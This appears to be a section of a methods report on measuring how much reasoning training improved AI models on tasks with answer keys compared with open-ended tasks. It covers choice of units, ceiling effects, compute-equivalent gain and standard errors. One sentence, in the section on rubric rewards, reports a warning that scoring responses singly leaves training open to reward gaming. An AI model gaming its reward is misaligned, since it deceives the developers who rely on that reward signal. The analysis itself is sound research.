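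In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned from written-out reasoning but had never been through reinforcement learning. They then trained it on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling (writing valid commands for other software), with a program supplying every reward. Its score rose by 5.0 points on AIME 2025 and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench, but by only 1.0 on GPQA and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. A program can mark all four tests, so sorting them by whether they have an answer key would put them in one group and hide this difference. The evidence is modest, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro may depend more on knowledge that practice at reasoning would not supply. Still, it suggests that checkable answers in a subject do little to improve a model's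 performance unless it is trained on that subject.

### Fixing the groups in advance

Sorting tasks by whether a model was trained on them is hard in practice. Pardinas and colleagues observe that even developers who release a model's parameters often do not disclose its full training recipe or its mix of domains, and OpenAI has released neither for o1. Researchers therefore have to guess which tasks a laboratory trained on. It is hard to guess fairly after seeing the results, because it is easy to assume that the laboratory worked on the tasks where scores rose a lot and neglected those where they stayed flat.

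Suppose reasoning training had the same effect on six tests, and the measured gains differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a researcher labelled the three tests with the largest gains "verifiable" and the other three "open-ended", the average gap between the groups would be about 7 points, even though the training helped both equally.

The classification of one ambiguous test can change the estimate considerably. Suppose scores rose by 30 points in mathematics, 25 in code, 20 in science, 2 in locating photographs and 3 in fiction, and the estimate is the average gain on verifiable tests minus the average gain in the comparison group. If locating photographs counts as verifiable, because a program can measure the error, the verifiable tests gained about 19 points on average and the estimate is about 16. If it counts as part of the comparison group, because the laboratory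 probably didn't train on it, the estimate is 22.5. Both choices are defensible, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the 2-point gain will be tempted by the one that gives the cleaner result.

The remedy is to write down the sorting rule before looking at any gains. The rule should state which property defines the treated group, what counts as evidence of that property, and how to handle tests where the evidence is missing. It helps to have someone who has not seen the scores do the sorting. Unclear tests can go into a separate group, and the researcher can report the estimate twice, counting that group first as verifiable and then as open-ended.

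### Biology, chemistry and physics

GPQA can test the idea that an answer key is enough, because its three subjects share a format but differ in content. OpenAI published scores by subject for GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, which both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain, GPT-4o to o1 |
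|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | **+7.6** |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | **+24.5** |
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 | **+33.3** |

Physics scores rose more than four times as much as biology scores, although both started at nearly the same level with GPT-4o. Having an answer key cannot explain the difference, since every question has one.

Multi-step deduction is a somewhat better explanation. Physics questions often require a calculation in which each line follows from the one before, while biology questions more often depend on knowing a particular fact. Balachandran and colleagues found a similar pattern in five reasoning models, which all scored lower on GPQA's chemistry and biology questions than on its physics questions, despite writing more tokens for chemistry and biology. But those are scores after training, and a subject's score can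 be low for reasons unrelated to how much it gained.

There are also only 19 biology questions, so each is worth 5.3 points and the whole gain amounts to about one and a half questions. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, o1 got 13 right, GPT-4o 12 and o1-preview 14. OpenAI did not publish gains for individual questions, but if they had a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% range for the biology gain would run from about −10 to +26, which includes the gain in chemistry. On the same assumption, the difference between physics and biology would be about 2.5 standard errors and probably real, but chemistry would not be clearly distinguishable from either.

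Even if the gap between physics and biology is real, it could have more than one explanation. Physics problems often have numerical answers, as competition mathematics problems do, so OpenAI could have collected them in bulk and trained on them. Training on mathematics could also have improved o1's physics, even if the training included no physics problems. Or o1's base model may have been pretrained on more physics than GPT-4o was.

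Deduction and checkability also overlap within GPQA. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that tries to turn the reasoning behind an answer into steps that a judge can check, and certifies the answer only if this works. In a trial on 65 GPQA Diamond questions, the system certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right. It certified all 7 answers in general physics and 5 of 7 in high-energy particle physics, but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. So physics, the subject that gained most, is also the one where the reasoning is easiest to check, and we can't tell from GPQA whether deduction or checkability mattered.

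Organic chemistry is also a problem for the deduction explanation. Planning a synthesis takes many steps, so if only the number of steps mattered, organic chemistry should benefit a great deal from reasoning training. *Theoria* attributes the low certification rate to the difficulty of formalizing this sort of reasoning. A more plausible version of the explanation is that training helps with steps that follow from one another by explicit rules. A checker can follow those steps, so this version is even harder to distinguish from the checkability explanation.

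### Epoch AI's survey

In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at how widely reasoning training had helped. It went through every benchmark in its collection that had scores for pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, averaged each side separately, and compared the averages. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points, for what Epoch AI thought was probably less than 20% more training compute. (It also converted some gains into compute-equivalent gains, the growth in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect.)

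This is good evidence that the benefits reached well beyond competition mathematics, but much weaker evidence on whether verifiable tasks gained more. Suppose that 4 of 40 benchmarks are flat, and that 36 of the 40 have answer keys. The headline figure is 10% whichever benchmarks are flat, but the claim that verifiable tasks gained more would look very strong if the flat ones were the 4 without keys and doubtful if all 4 had keys.

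Epoch AI's warning about the bias toward easily verified tasks applies to its own collection. It chose that collection for importance to AI progress or the economy, so its 10% figure is not an estimate for tasks in general. Balachandran and colleagues' study has the same limitation. It found that reasoning models helped on all eight of its tasks, which ranged from olympiad mathematics to planning meetings, but all eight have checkable answers. The study describes several of them as "open ended", meaning only that the model writes its own answer instead of picking an option. One of these is finding a meeting time that suits everyone's constraints, which a program can check.

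### GeoBench

Scores barely changed on GeoBench, a benchmark that a program can mark exactly. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page, the model sees photographs from the online game GeoGuessr and must give the latitude, longitude and country. Each guess earns up to 5,000 points, and the score falls exponentially with distance from the true location. The task meets all of Wei's criteria, including a graded score, which most benchmarks lack.

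Epoch AI suggests that laboratories worked less on GeoBench's task than on mathematics, and that models' ability to interpret images may limit their performance. If laboratories did not train on the task, GeoBench belongs in the comparison group, and its flat scores fit the claim. If its exact scoring puts it in the verifiable group, the same scores count against the claim. No laboratory has published a training mix that settles the question, so under a rule fixed in advance GeoBench would go with the unclear tests.

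Geolocation may not have been flat. GeoBench tested most models on 100 photographs from its main map, but tested some of the more expensive ones on as few as 20. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,602 Street View images and found a median error of 183 km for o1 and 216 km for GPT-4o. The error for o1 was 15% lower, but the difference would be hard to see in a score that falls exponentially with distance. If the score fell by a factor of 2.7 every 1,500 km (an assumed figure), the two medians would be worth about 4,430 and 4,330 points out of 5,000.

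Another trial favoured a reasoning model. In June 2025 the investigative journalism group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high was the clear winner, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. But the trial ranked models against each other and did not compare them before and after reasoning training, so o4-mini-high may have won because it was better at interpreting images.

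Locating a photograph involves some deduction. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, a master's student, worked out where a picture of a road was taken. The house's red roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed it to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia, and the flat, wide signposts pointed to Spain. Each of these few steps depends on noticing a detail and knowing what it means, so reasoning training may add little if the model doesn't notice the signposts.

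### The falling ball

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) also relies on images, but here reasoning models did notably better on average. Epoch AI's *VPCT* page describes 100 pictures, each showing a ball above ramps, with three buckets at the bottom. The model must predict which bucket the ball will land in. Three volunteers all scored 100%.

So an image in the question does not by itself prevent gains. In VPCT, a model has to follow the ball from one ramp to the next, and an early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong. This is closer to multi-step deduction than recognizing a signpost is, so the deduction explanation fits the contrast between VPCT and GeoBench fairly well. However, it explains only two results, both already known, and several models' VPCT scores come from a single run. Epoch AI considers ease of verification and dependence on images probably relevant, but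 finds it hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark.

### Stories with checkable constraints

Some training tasks look open-ended but have a verifiable reward. Apriel-Reasoner's training included about 95,000 instruction-following prompts for tasks such as summarizing or creative writing, each with one or more constraints that a program could check. For example, the model might have to write a story in exactly three paragraphs, under 200 words, with no commas. The reward was the fraction of constraints met, so a story that met two of the three would earn 0.67 regardless of its quality.

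It is clearer to classify each test by what earns marks than by its subject or by what training rewarded. Suppose a model is trained on story writing but rewarded only for obeying constraints that can be checked. A test of whether it obeyed the constraints is verifiable, and a test in which readers choose the better story is open-ended. Sorting by subject would put both tests in the comparison group as creative writing, while sorting by reward would put both in the treated group, although the model had no incentive to write a better story.

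Instruction following made up 10% of Apriel-Reasoner's training attempts and gave the model some practice at writing stories and summaries, which may have affected how well it writes. Pardinas and colleagues tested mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, but not writing quality, so nobody knows whether the practice helped or hurt.

### Code and imperfect tests

Code counts as verifiable in nearly every account, but a set of test cases is a weaker check than a known numerical answer. A faulty program can pass if none of the cases exposes the fault, and a correct one can fail because of formatting. If the gains come from accurate checking, models should improve less at code than at mathematics.

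*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) did find smaller gains in code, but for a model trained to choose between solutions rather than to solve problems. The model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was given a problem with several candidate solutions and rewarded for picking a correct one. The table shows its results with eight candidates per problem, before training and after training on the same subject. HMMT is another mathematics competition. "Ceiling" is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which is the highest possible score.

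| Test | Before | After | Ceiling | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 76% |
| AIME 2025 | 38.3 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 73% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 53.3 | 36% |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.7 | 36.8 | 45.6 | 20% |

The average gain was about 14 points in mathematics and 2 in code. The low ceiling in code accounts for some of that difference, but the model also achieved a smaller share of the possible gain. Toshniwal and colleagues partly blame noisy test cases. They also point out that judging a program involves more factors, such as unusual inputs and running time, which would make code harder to learn even with perfect tests. They also trained with 16 attempts per problem in mathematics and 8 in code. The model they trained only on mathematics scored 36.5 on code, almost the same as the one they trained on code. So training on code added very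 little beyond what training on mathematics gave, which is consistent with a weak training signal or a small model that had reached its limit.

Apriel-Reasoner, by contrast, gained 9.4 points in code, nearly double its gain on AIME, although mathematics took up 40% of the training attempts and code 25%. In a second version, with a different penalty for long answers, code rose by 6.3 points and AIME fell by 1.6. The starting model already scored 73.3 on AIME, so it may have had less room to improve there. A larger share of training did not reliably raise scores either. When Pardinas and colleagues split training evenly between code and mathematics, the model scored 67.2 on code, compared with 70.8 with the broader mix.

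The two studies together do not settle the question about noise, because code differs from mathematics in too many other ways. A better experiment would use a single set of problems, introduce known amounts of error into the checker, and measure how quickly the gains shrink.

### Training on open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks also became a more problematic comparison group during 2025 and 2026, because researchers have been finding ways to apply reinforcement learning to them.

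One popular method uses a rubric, a list of criteria for judging responses to a particular request. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include naming the warning signs of a heart attack and saying when to call an ambulance. A model judge marks each response against the list, and the marks become the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their best version improved on training with a single overall rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of responses to health questions, and by 7% on GPQA Diamond. These are relative improvements over another method that also used a model judge, so they do not show how much a model gains compared with no such training. The GPQA result shows again that whether a test has an answer key is a poor guide to how a model was trained, because GPQA has a key and the score rose after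 training with rubrics.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes two systems that extend the approach. One draws its rubrics for open-ended questions from web pages. The other combines verifiable and rubric rewards and does better than with either alone. For writing, *Open Rubric System* (2026) cites work from 2025 that used a reward model to compare pairs of responses. The paper also warns that scoring responses one at a time leaves training vulnerable to reward gaming, so rubrics have not solved this old problem with learned rewards.

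These papers show what developers could do, but there is less evidence of what the large laboratories did with their products. DeepSeek disclosed that R1's training included preference-based rewards, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad included general techniques for improving models on hard-to-verify tasks. Neither source shows how much training a 2026 chatbot has had in writing letters.

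In the invented example from the start, the estimate was 30 − 10 = 20 points. If the developer had also used rubrics to train on open-ended tasks, and this had added 8 points to scores on those tasks, the estimate would drop to 12, even though training with answer keys was just as effective. Pairs from late 2024 and early 2025 are therefore more useful for this test than newer ones, although even R1 had some training on open-ended tasks. With a pair from 2026, a small β could mean that answer keys matter little, or that rubrics work nearly as well.

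## Putting gains from different tests on one scale

After sorting the tests into two groups, the researcher subtracts one group's gain from the other's. This makes sense only if the gains are in the same unit. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4o and o1 show how much the comparison depends on the unit. Each score below is the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MathVista and MMMU contain questions that include images.

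| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 3.34 | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 34.5 | 2.49 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 1.20 | 54% |
| MathVista | 63.8 | 73.9 | 10.1 | 0.47 | 28% |
| MMMU | 69.1 | 78.2 | 9.1 | 0.47 | 29% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 0.34 | 20% |
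| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 | 0.30 | 23% |

The last three columns describe the same change in different ways. With scores written as fractions:

gain in points = 100 × (after − before)

gain in log-odds = ln(after ÷ (1 − after)) − ln(before ÷ (1 − before))

share of errors removed = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

On MMLU, GPT-4o got 88 questions right for every 12 it got wrong, odds of 7.3 to 1. For o1 the odds were 9.9 to 1, or 1.35 times as high, and the natural logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30. On AIME the odds rose 28-fold, from about 0.1 to 2.9, and the natural logarithm of 28 is about 3.3.

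OpenAI also reported Codeforces ratings of 808 for GPT-4o and 1,673 for o1, but these do not belong in the table because they are Elo ratings, which rank contestants by their results against one another. Under the usual Elo formula, the 865-point difference multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 145, a log-odds gain of 5.0. That would be the largest gain in the column, but it refers to the odds of beating a person rather than solving a problem. OpenAI also allowed ten submissions.

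The announcement gives two AIME scores for GPT-4o: 9.3% in its table and an average of 12%, or 1.8 out of 15 problems, in its text. Using the higher score reduces the gain only from 65.1 to 62.4 points. In log-odds, the gain falls from 3.34 to 3.06, a drop almost as large as the whole gain on MMLU. Small discrepancies in a score make a large difference in log-odds when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

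### When the unit changes the answer

The biology score rose by almost three times as many points as the MMLU score, but the two gains are close in log-odds, and errors fell by a larger share on MMLU. Similarly, the AIME score rose by nearly twice as many points as the MATH score, but o1 removed a larger share of the errors on MATH.

All three measures are valid. A student who wants as many right answers as possible cares about points. A firm that pays someone to correct every wrong answer cares about errors. Raising accuracy from 88% to 94% halves the firm's bill, while raising it from 10% to 16% cuts the bill by only 7%.

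The choice also affects the estimate for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, where the contrast between verifiable and open-ended tests was about 23 points. Here are the same gains in all three units:

| Measure | AIME | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 40.6 | 29.7 | 17.6 | 6.8 | **23** |
| Log-odds | 1.81 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.71 | **0.61** |
| Share of errors removed | 67% | 47% | 59% | 47% | **4 percentage points** |

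On average, R1 gained nearly three times as much on the verifiable tests as on the open-ended ones in points and 1.7 times as much in log-odds, but it removed almost equal shares of the errors, 57% and 53%. V3 already scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on ArenaHard, so R1 could gain at most 30 points on the first and 14.5 on the second. These two scores are win rates, so an error on either test is a comparison that the model did not win. Citing the 23 points as evidence for the claim therefore also requires explaining why points are the right unit.

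### Ceilings and floors

A model's largest possible gain is 100 points minus its earlier score. On MMLU, o1 could gain at most 12 points over GPT-4o. It gained 2.8 and scored higher in 54 of the 57 subjects. OpenAI said that the best models did so well on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, that these tests no longer distinguished between them.

The realistic maximum score is often below 100%, because some answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose 5% of MMLU's answers were wrong and no good model gave those wrong answers. GPT-4o would then have had only 7 points left to gain, and o1 would have removed 40% of the avoidable errors instead of 23%. With a maximum of 95%, the log-odds gain would rise from 0.30 to 0.54.

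Near a ceiling, small differences in score also change the log-odds gain a lot. The early version o1-preview scored 92.3 on MMLU, 1.5 points higher than the finished o1. Using o1-preview as the "after" model raises the gain from 0.30 to 0.49 in log-odds. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. The two models may have differed, or something in the testing may have changed.

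A model that guesses on a four-option test still gets about 25%. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting 25 from each score and dividing by 75, so that guessing counts as zero. The correction raises the log-odds gain on GPQA Diamond from 1.20 to 1.49, because GPT-4o's 50.6% was fairly close to the guessing level. On MMLU, where both scores were far above that level, the gain barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.31. The share of errors removed stays the same, because the correction increases both the percentage-point gain and GPT-4o's errors by a third.

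Floors can also hide progress. A new version of a chat model may be better at competition mathematics than the old one, yet both may score close to zero. If a researcher then uses the new version as the "before", they will credit reasoning training with the whole later rise in scores, even if the earlier improvement contributed to it.

### Parallel on which scale?

In the invented example at the start of the report, open-ended tests rose from 50 to 60. If trends were parallel in points, verifiable tests would have risen from 40 to 50 without reasoning training. Parallel trends in log-odds give the same figure, because the two scales give similar results in the middle of the range. The results differ more towards the ends. The table below shows the score a verifiable test would have reached from various starting points if it had matched the open-ended tests' rise from 50 to 60, which multiplies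 the odds by 1.5.

| Starting score | Expected if parallel in points | Expected if parallel in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 14 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 100 | 93 |
| 95 | 105 | 97 |

The standard difference-in-differences method can produce impossible results, such as a score of 105%. Athey and Imbens (2002), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models*, point out that this can happen whenever the outcome is a probability, and that researchers usually respond by switching to a scale such as log-odds without much economic justification.

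The choice of scale matters more for some tests than others. Suppose open-ended tests had gained those same 10 points between GPT-4o and o1. An equal gain would have brought AIME to about 19% on one scale and 13% on the other. o1 scored 74%, so the choice hardly affects the conclusion. It matters more for MMLU, where an equal gain would have brought the score to 98% or 92%, leaving o1's 90.8% about seven points short on the first scale and one point short on the second.

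Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when a researcher can ignore the choice of scale. For parallel trends to hold on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order, it is not enough for the two groups' averages to move together. Without the treatment, the share of units below any given score must change by the same amount in both groups. That can happen in essentially three situations:

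- The treatment was assigned as if at random, so the groups have the same distribution of outcomes.
- Neither group's distribution would have changed over time.
- Part of each group fits the first description and the rest fits the second.

AI benchmarks fit none of these conditions well. Laboratories did not choose at random which subjects to train on, and scores were already rising steadily before reasoning models existed. Roth and colleagues expect the conditions to fail in most settings where economists use the method, too.

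Roth and Sant'Anna tested whether trends were parallel on every scale by comparing American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015 with states that did not. For the condition to hold, the share of people earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour in the states that raised it would have had to fall below zero, which is as impossible as a score of 105%. When they started from 2010 instead, the data no longer ruled the condition out.

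They also identify an exception, but it does not cover log-odds. If an outcome has only two possible values, such as right or wrong, parallel trends do not depend on the numbers assigned to them. Marking right answers 5 and wrong ones 2, for example, only stretches and shifts every average. Log-odds transform the average itself rather than the mark on each question.

Athey and Imbens propose an alternative, changes-in-changes, which compares ranks instead of amounts. Suppose a mathematics test started at 40%, and 30% of the open-ended tests started below that. If 30% of the open-ended tests are below 52% after the new model's release, the method estimates that the mathematics test would have reached 52% without reasoning training. Squeezing or stretching the scale doesn't change the tests' ranks, so the answer is the same in points and in log-odds.

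But the method needs enough comparison tests to form a distribution, so it is useless with only two or three. If no open-ended test started as low as AIME's 9.3%, AIME has no match. The method also assumes that a mathematics test and a writing test with the same starting score would have gained equally without reasoning training, although 40% may mean very different things on the two. Using individual questions instead of whole tests provides more data, but Athey and Imbens need a fairly strong extra assumption to estimate a single effect for yes-or-no outcomes. Without it, they get only a range.

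### A reason to prefer log-odds

Roth and Sant'Anna also accept an argument from knowledge of the subject that trends should be parallel on one scale in particular. For AI, the best candidate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

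where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, each model has one capability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary. If they are all about equally hard, a modest improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and the slope is steep.

Taking log-odds of both sides removes the curve and leaves slope × (capability − difficulty). The difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so

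log-odds gain = slope × gain in capability

This is a decent argument for log-odds over points, since a test's difficulty no longer matters. But the same general improvement produces equal log-odds gains on two benchmarks only if their slopes are equal. Ho and colleagues put the general capability of GPT-4o at 1.77 and that of o1, at its high thinking setting, at 2.28, a gain of 0.51. If only general capability had changed, AIME's slope would have to be about eleven times MMLU's to account for log-odds gains of 3.34 on AIME and 0.30 on MMLU.

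A researcher could test this by estimating the slopes from ordinary chat models and then dividing each log-odds gain by its test's slope. If the gain on AIME were still far larger, general improvement would not explain it. The slope estimates should exclude reasoning models, because their rapid rise in mathematics would make the slopes of mathematics tests look steep, and the correction would then remove part of the effect being measured. Ho and colleagues used all their models because they had a different purpose, and they think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

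Ho and colleagues recognize that one number cannot fully describe a model. Several Claude models did better than expected from their general capability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse than expected on GeoBench, where Google's Gemini models did better than expected. They take this as weak evidence that the companies concentrated on different skills. A difference-in-differences estimate measures the same kind of departure from general capability, but in the gains between a single pair of models.

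### Compute-equivalent gain

Another way to reach a common unit is to ask how much more pretraining would have brought the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose, because 5% on one benchmark may represent more progress than 5% on another. Compute here means the total amount of calculation in training. Epoch AI applied the idea to reasoning models in three steps:

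1. Take a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute.
2. Find the point on the curve where the score equals that of the reasoning model, and read off the compute.
3. Divide this figure by the compute of the non-reasoning model in the pair.

If the curve is the S-shape from the previous section and passes through the earlier model's score, the result is closely related to log-odds:

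compute-equivalent gain = 10^(log-odds gain ÷ b)

where b is the amount by which ten times more compute raises the log-odds on that benchmark. Suppose b is 1.25 for GPQA (an invented value). The log-odds gain of 1.20 then gives 10^0.96, or about 9. So the method divides by a slope, much as one can with Ho and colleagues' model, but takes the slope from pretraining compute.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across science and mathematics tests and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, its estimates of this gain range from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token thinking budget, the gain was four times as high on Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition, as on GPQA.

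That factor of four comes closest to a difference-in-differences estimate, but it compares mathematics with science, and both tests have answer keys. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude models did the reverse, so the order of the benchmarks wasn't stable. For personal writing, Epoch AI suggests a gain of effectively 1x, meaning no benefit, but it bases this on OpenAI's report of people's preferences, not on a fitted curve. Nobody has yet made the most important comparison, between checkable and open-ended work, on this scale.

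The formula suggests that doing so would be hard. If ten times more compute raised the log-odds on a writing test by only 0.25, a log-odds gain of 1.20 would correspond to about 63,000 times more compute. If extra pretraining didn't raise the score at all, no amount of compute would match the gain, and the method couldn't produce a figure. A very large figure may therefore mean that pretraining is a poor way to improve the skill, not that the new training was unusually effective.

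Davidson and colleagues found what looks like such a case in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with chat training. Its compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but it had no gain on many more. Pretraining alone probably does little to make a model follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments, often as lower bounds, and caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times more training.

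Epoch AI calls its own estimates highly uncertain, for several reasons:

- Reasoning models score higher partly because they think for longer, so the estimate depends on how long the tester lets them think.
- Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. A fit that ignores this makes compute look too effective, which risks making the gain from reasoning too small.
- The curves rest on few models, and some test questions may have been in the training data.
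- Some of the pairs, such as GPT-4o and o3, are doubtful.
- A large gain can imply more pretraining than the world's supply of text would support, so the equivalent model is hypothetical.

Epoch AI could not include most model families. It had too few scores to fit curves for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

Another assumption, which does not always hold, is that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. In a later newsletter on progress in AI software, Epoch AI reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If reasoning training behaves similarly, a figure measured on GPT-4o would not apply to a much smaller or larger model.

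### How much one question weighs

AIME has 15 questions per exam, so each is worth 6.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from all the questions that someone might have written. For answers that are right or wrong, the standard error is then

√(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

A score of 74.4% on 15 questions has a standard error of about 11 points. Averaging many attempts at each question reduces this error, but only up to a point, because the questions stay the same. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of the variance. With 15 questions, that would reduce the standard error from 12.9 points to 7.5.

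Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, the usual way to get a 95% interval, fails on very small tests. A model that gets all 15 questions right has a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. For 15 out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%, and for 11 out of 15 it runs from 48% to 89%.

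Since both models in a pair answer the same questions, it is better to calculate the gain on each question and then the standard error of those gains. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. Miller calculates that if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third without further testing. But pairing requires results for individual questions, which developers rarely include in their announcements.

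### Why more questions do not help much

All of this concerns whether o1 is really better at questions like those on AIME. It does not settle whether verifiable domains in general gain more, because the questions within a domain are not independent evidence about that. If OpenAI happened to collect excellent geometry problems for training, scores on all the geometry questions would rise together.

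Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on a smaller scale with GSM-Symbolic, a test built from templates of school arithmetic problems, each with many variants that differ in details such as the numbers. He repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a model's score varied. When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates, with 10 variants of each, it was 9.2.

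The textbook formula behind this says that grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. For Qiu's templates ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. Take the earlier example of 5,000 questions in five domains, and suppose that the gains within a domain have a correlation of only 0.05. The variance is then 51 times as large as it would be with independent questions, which leaves the equivalent of 98. Adding another 5,000 questions in the same five domains would raise that to just 99. Adding five new domains would double it.

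If each test counts as one observation, the standard formula for comparing two small groups gives the 23-point contrast in the V3 and R1 figures a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +56. The formula assumes that gains across domains follow a bell curve, and four numbers are too few to confirm that.

A permutation test avoids this assumption. The researcher reassigns the labels "verifiable" and "open-ended" to the observed gains in every possible way and counts how often the contrast is at least as large as the real one. With three benchmarks on each side, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value of a one-sided test cannot go below 1 in 20, or 0.05. It reaches that minimum whenever all three verifiable benchmarks gained more than all three open-ended ones, whether the gap is 2 points or 60. A two-sided test cannot go below 0.10. With four benchmarks on each side, there are 70 ways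 to assign the labels, and the one-sided minimum falls to 0.014.

The comparison of V3 and R1 has two tests of each kind, so the labels "verifiable" and "open-ended" can be arranged in only six ways. Both verifiable tests gained more than both open-ended ones in points and in log-odds, so the p-value on either scale is 1/6, the lowest possible. When gains are measured by the share of errors removed, two of the other arrangements give a larger contrast, so the p-value is 3/6.

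Counting related benchmarks separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. AIME and MATH both consist of competition mathematics, so with LiveCodeBench they cover closer to two domains than three. Ho and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their own method, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

Clustered standard errors are the usual way to account for grouped questions, and Miller found that they could be three times as large as ordinary standard errors on a reading test. But they rely on estimating the variation between groups from the groups in the sample, which doesn't work with only a handful of groups. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole groups, on SWE-bench Verified. When the tasks came from two software projects, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 53%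 of the time, and with one project they never did.

He solved this by estimating the variation from other models' results on the same benchmark. A researcher could do something similar here by collecting earlier upgrades from one chat model to the next, calculating how much the gains usually differ between domains, and checking whether the difference after reasoning training is unusually large. The earlier upgrades must not include reasoning training, or the estimate of the usual variation will be too high.

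### What to report

A comparison should give the raw scores first, each with its number of questions and standard error, so that readers can convert them to other units. It should then give the gains in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of errors removed, with one of these chosen as the main measure before anyone has seen the gains. Log-odds are a reasonable default because they never imply a score below 0% or above 100% and they fit the S-curves that benchmarks tend to follow. However, they are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, and the slopes of the curves still differ between benchmarks. If checkable tasks gained more on one measure but less on another, the data do not show which kind of task gained more.

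It also helps to correct multiple-choice scores for guessing and to repeat the estimate without the tests where an ordinary upgrade might have reached the ceiling. A compute-equivalent gain is worth adding only where a curve fits several models of the same family and the reasoning model's score is within or not far beyond the range of the data.

The comparison needs two estimates of uncertainty. The first is calculated from the paired results on individual questions and applies to these particular tests. The second treats each domain as one observation, counting near-duplicates such as AIME and MATH as one domain, and applies to verifiable and open-ended work in general. If either the verifiable or the open-ended group has fewer than four domains, listing every domain's gain is more informative than giving a p-value.

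## Measuring gains in writing and conversation

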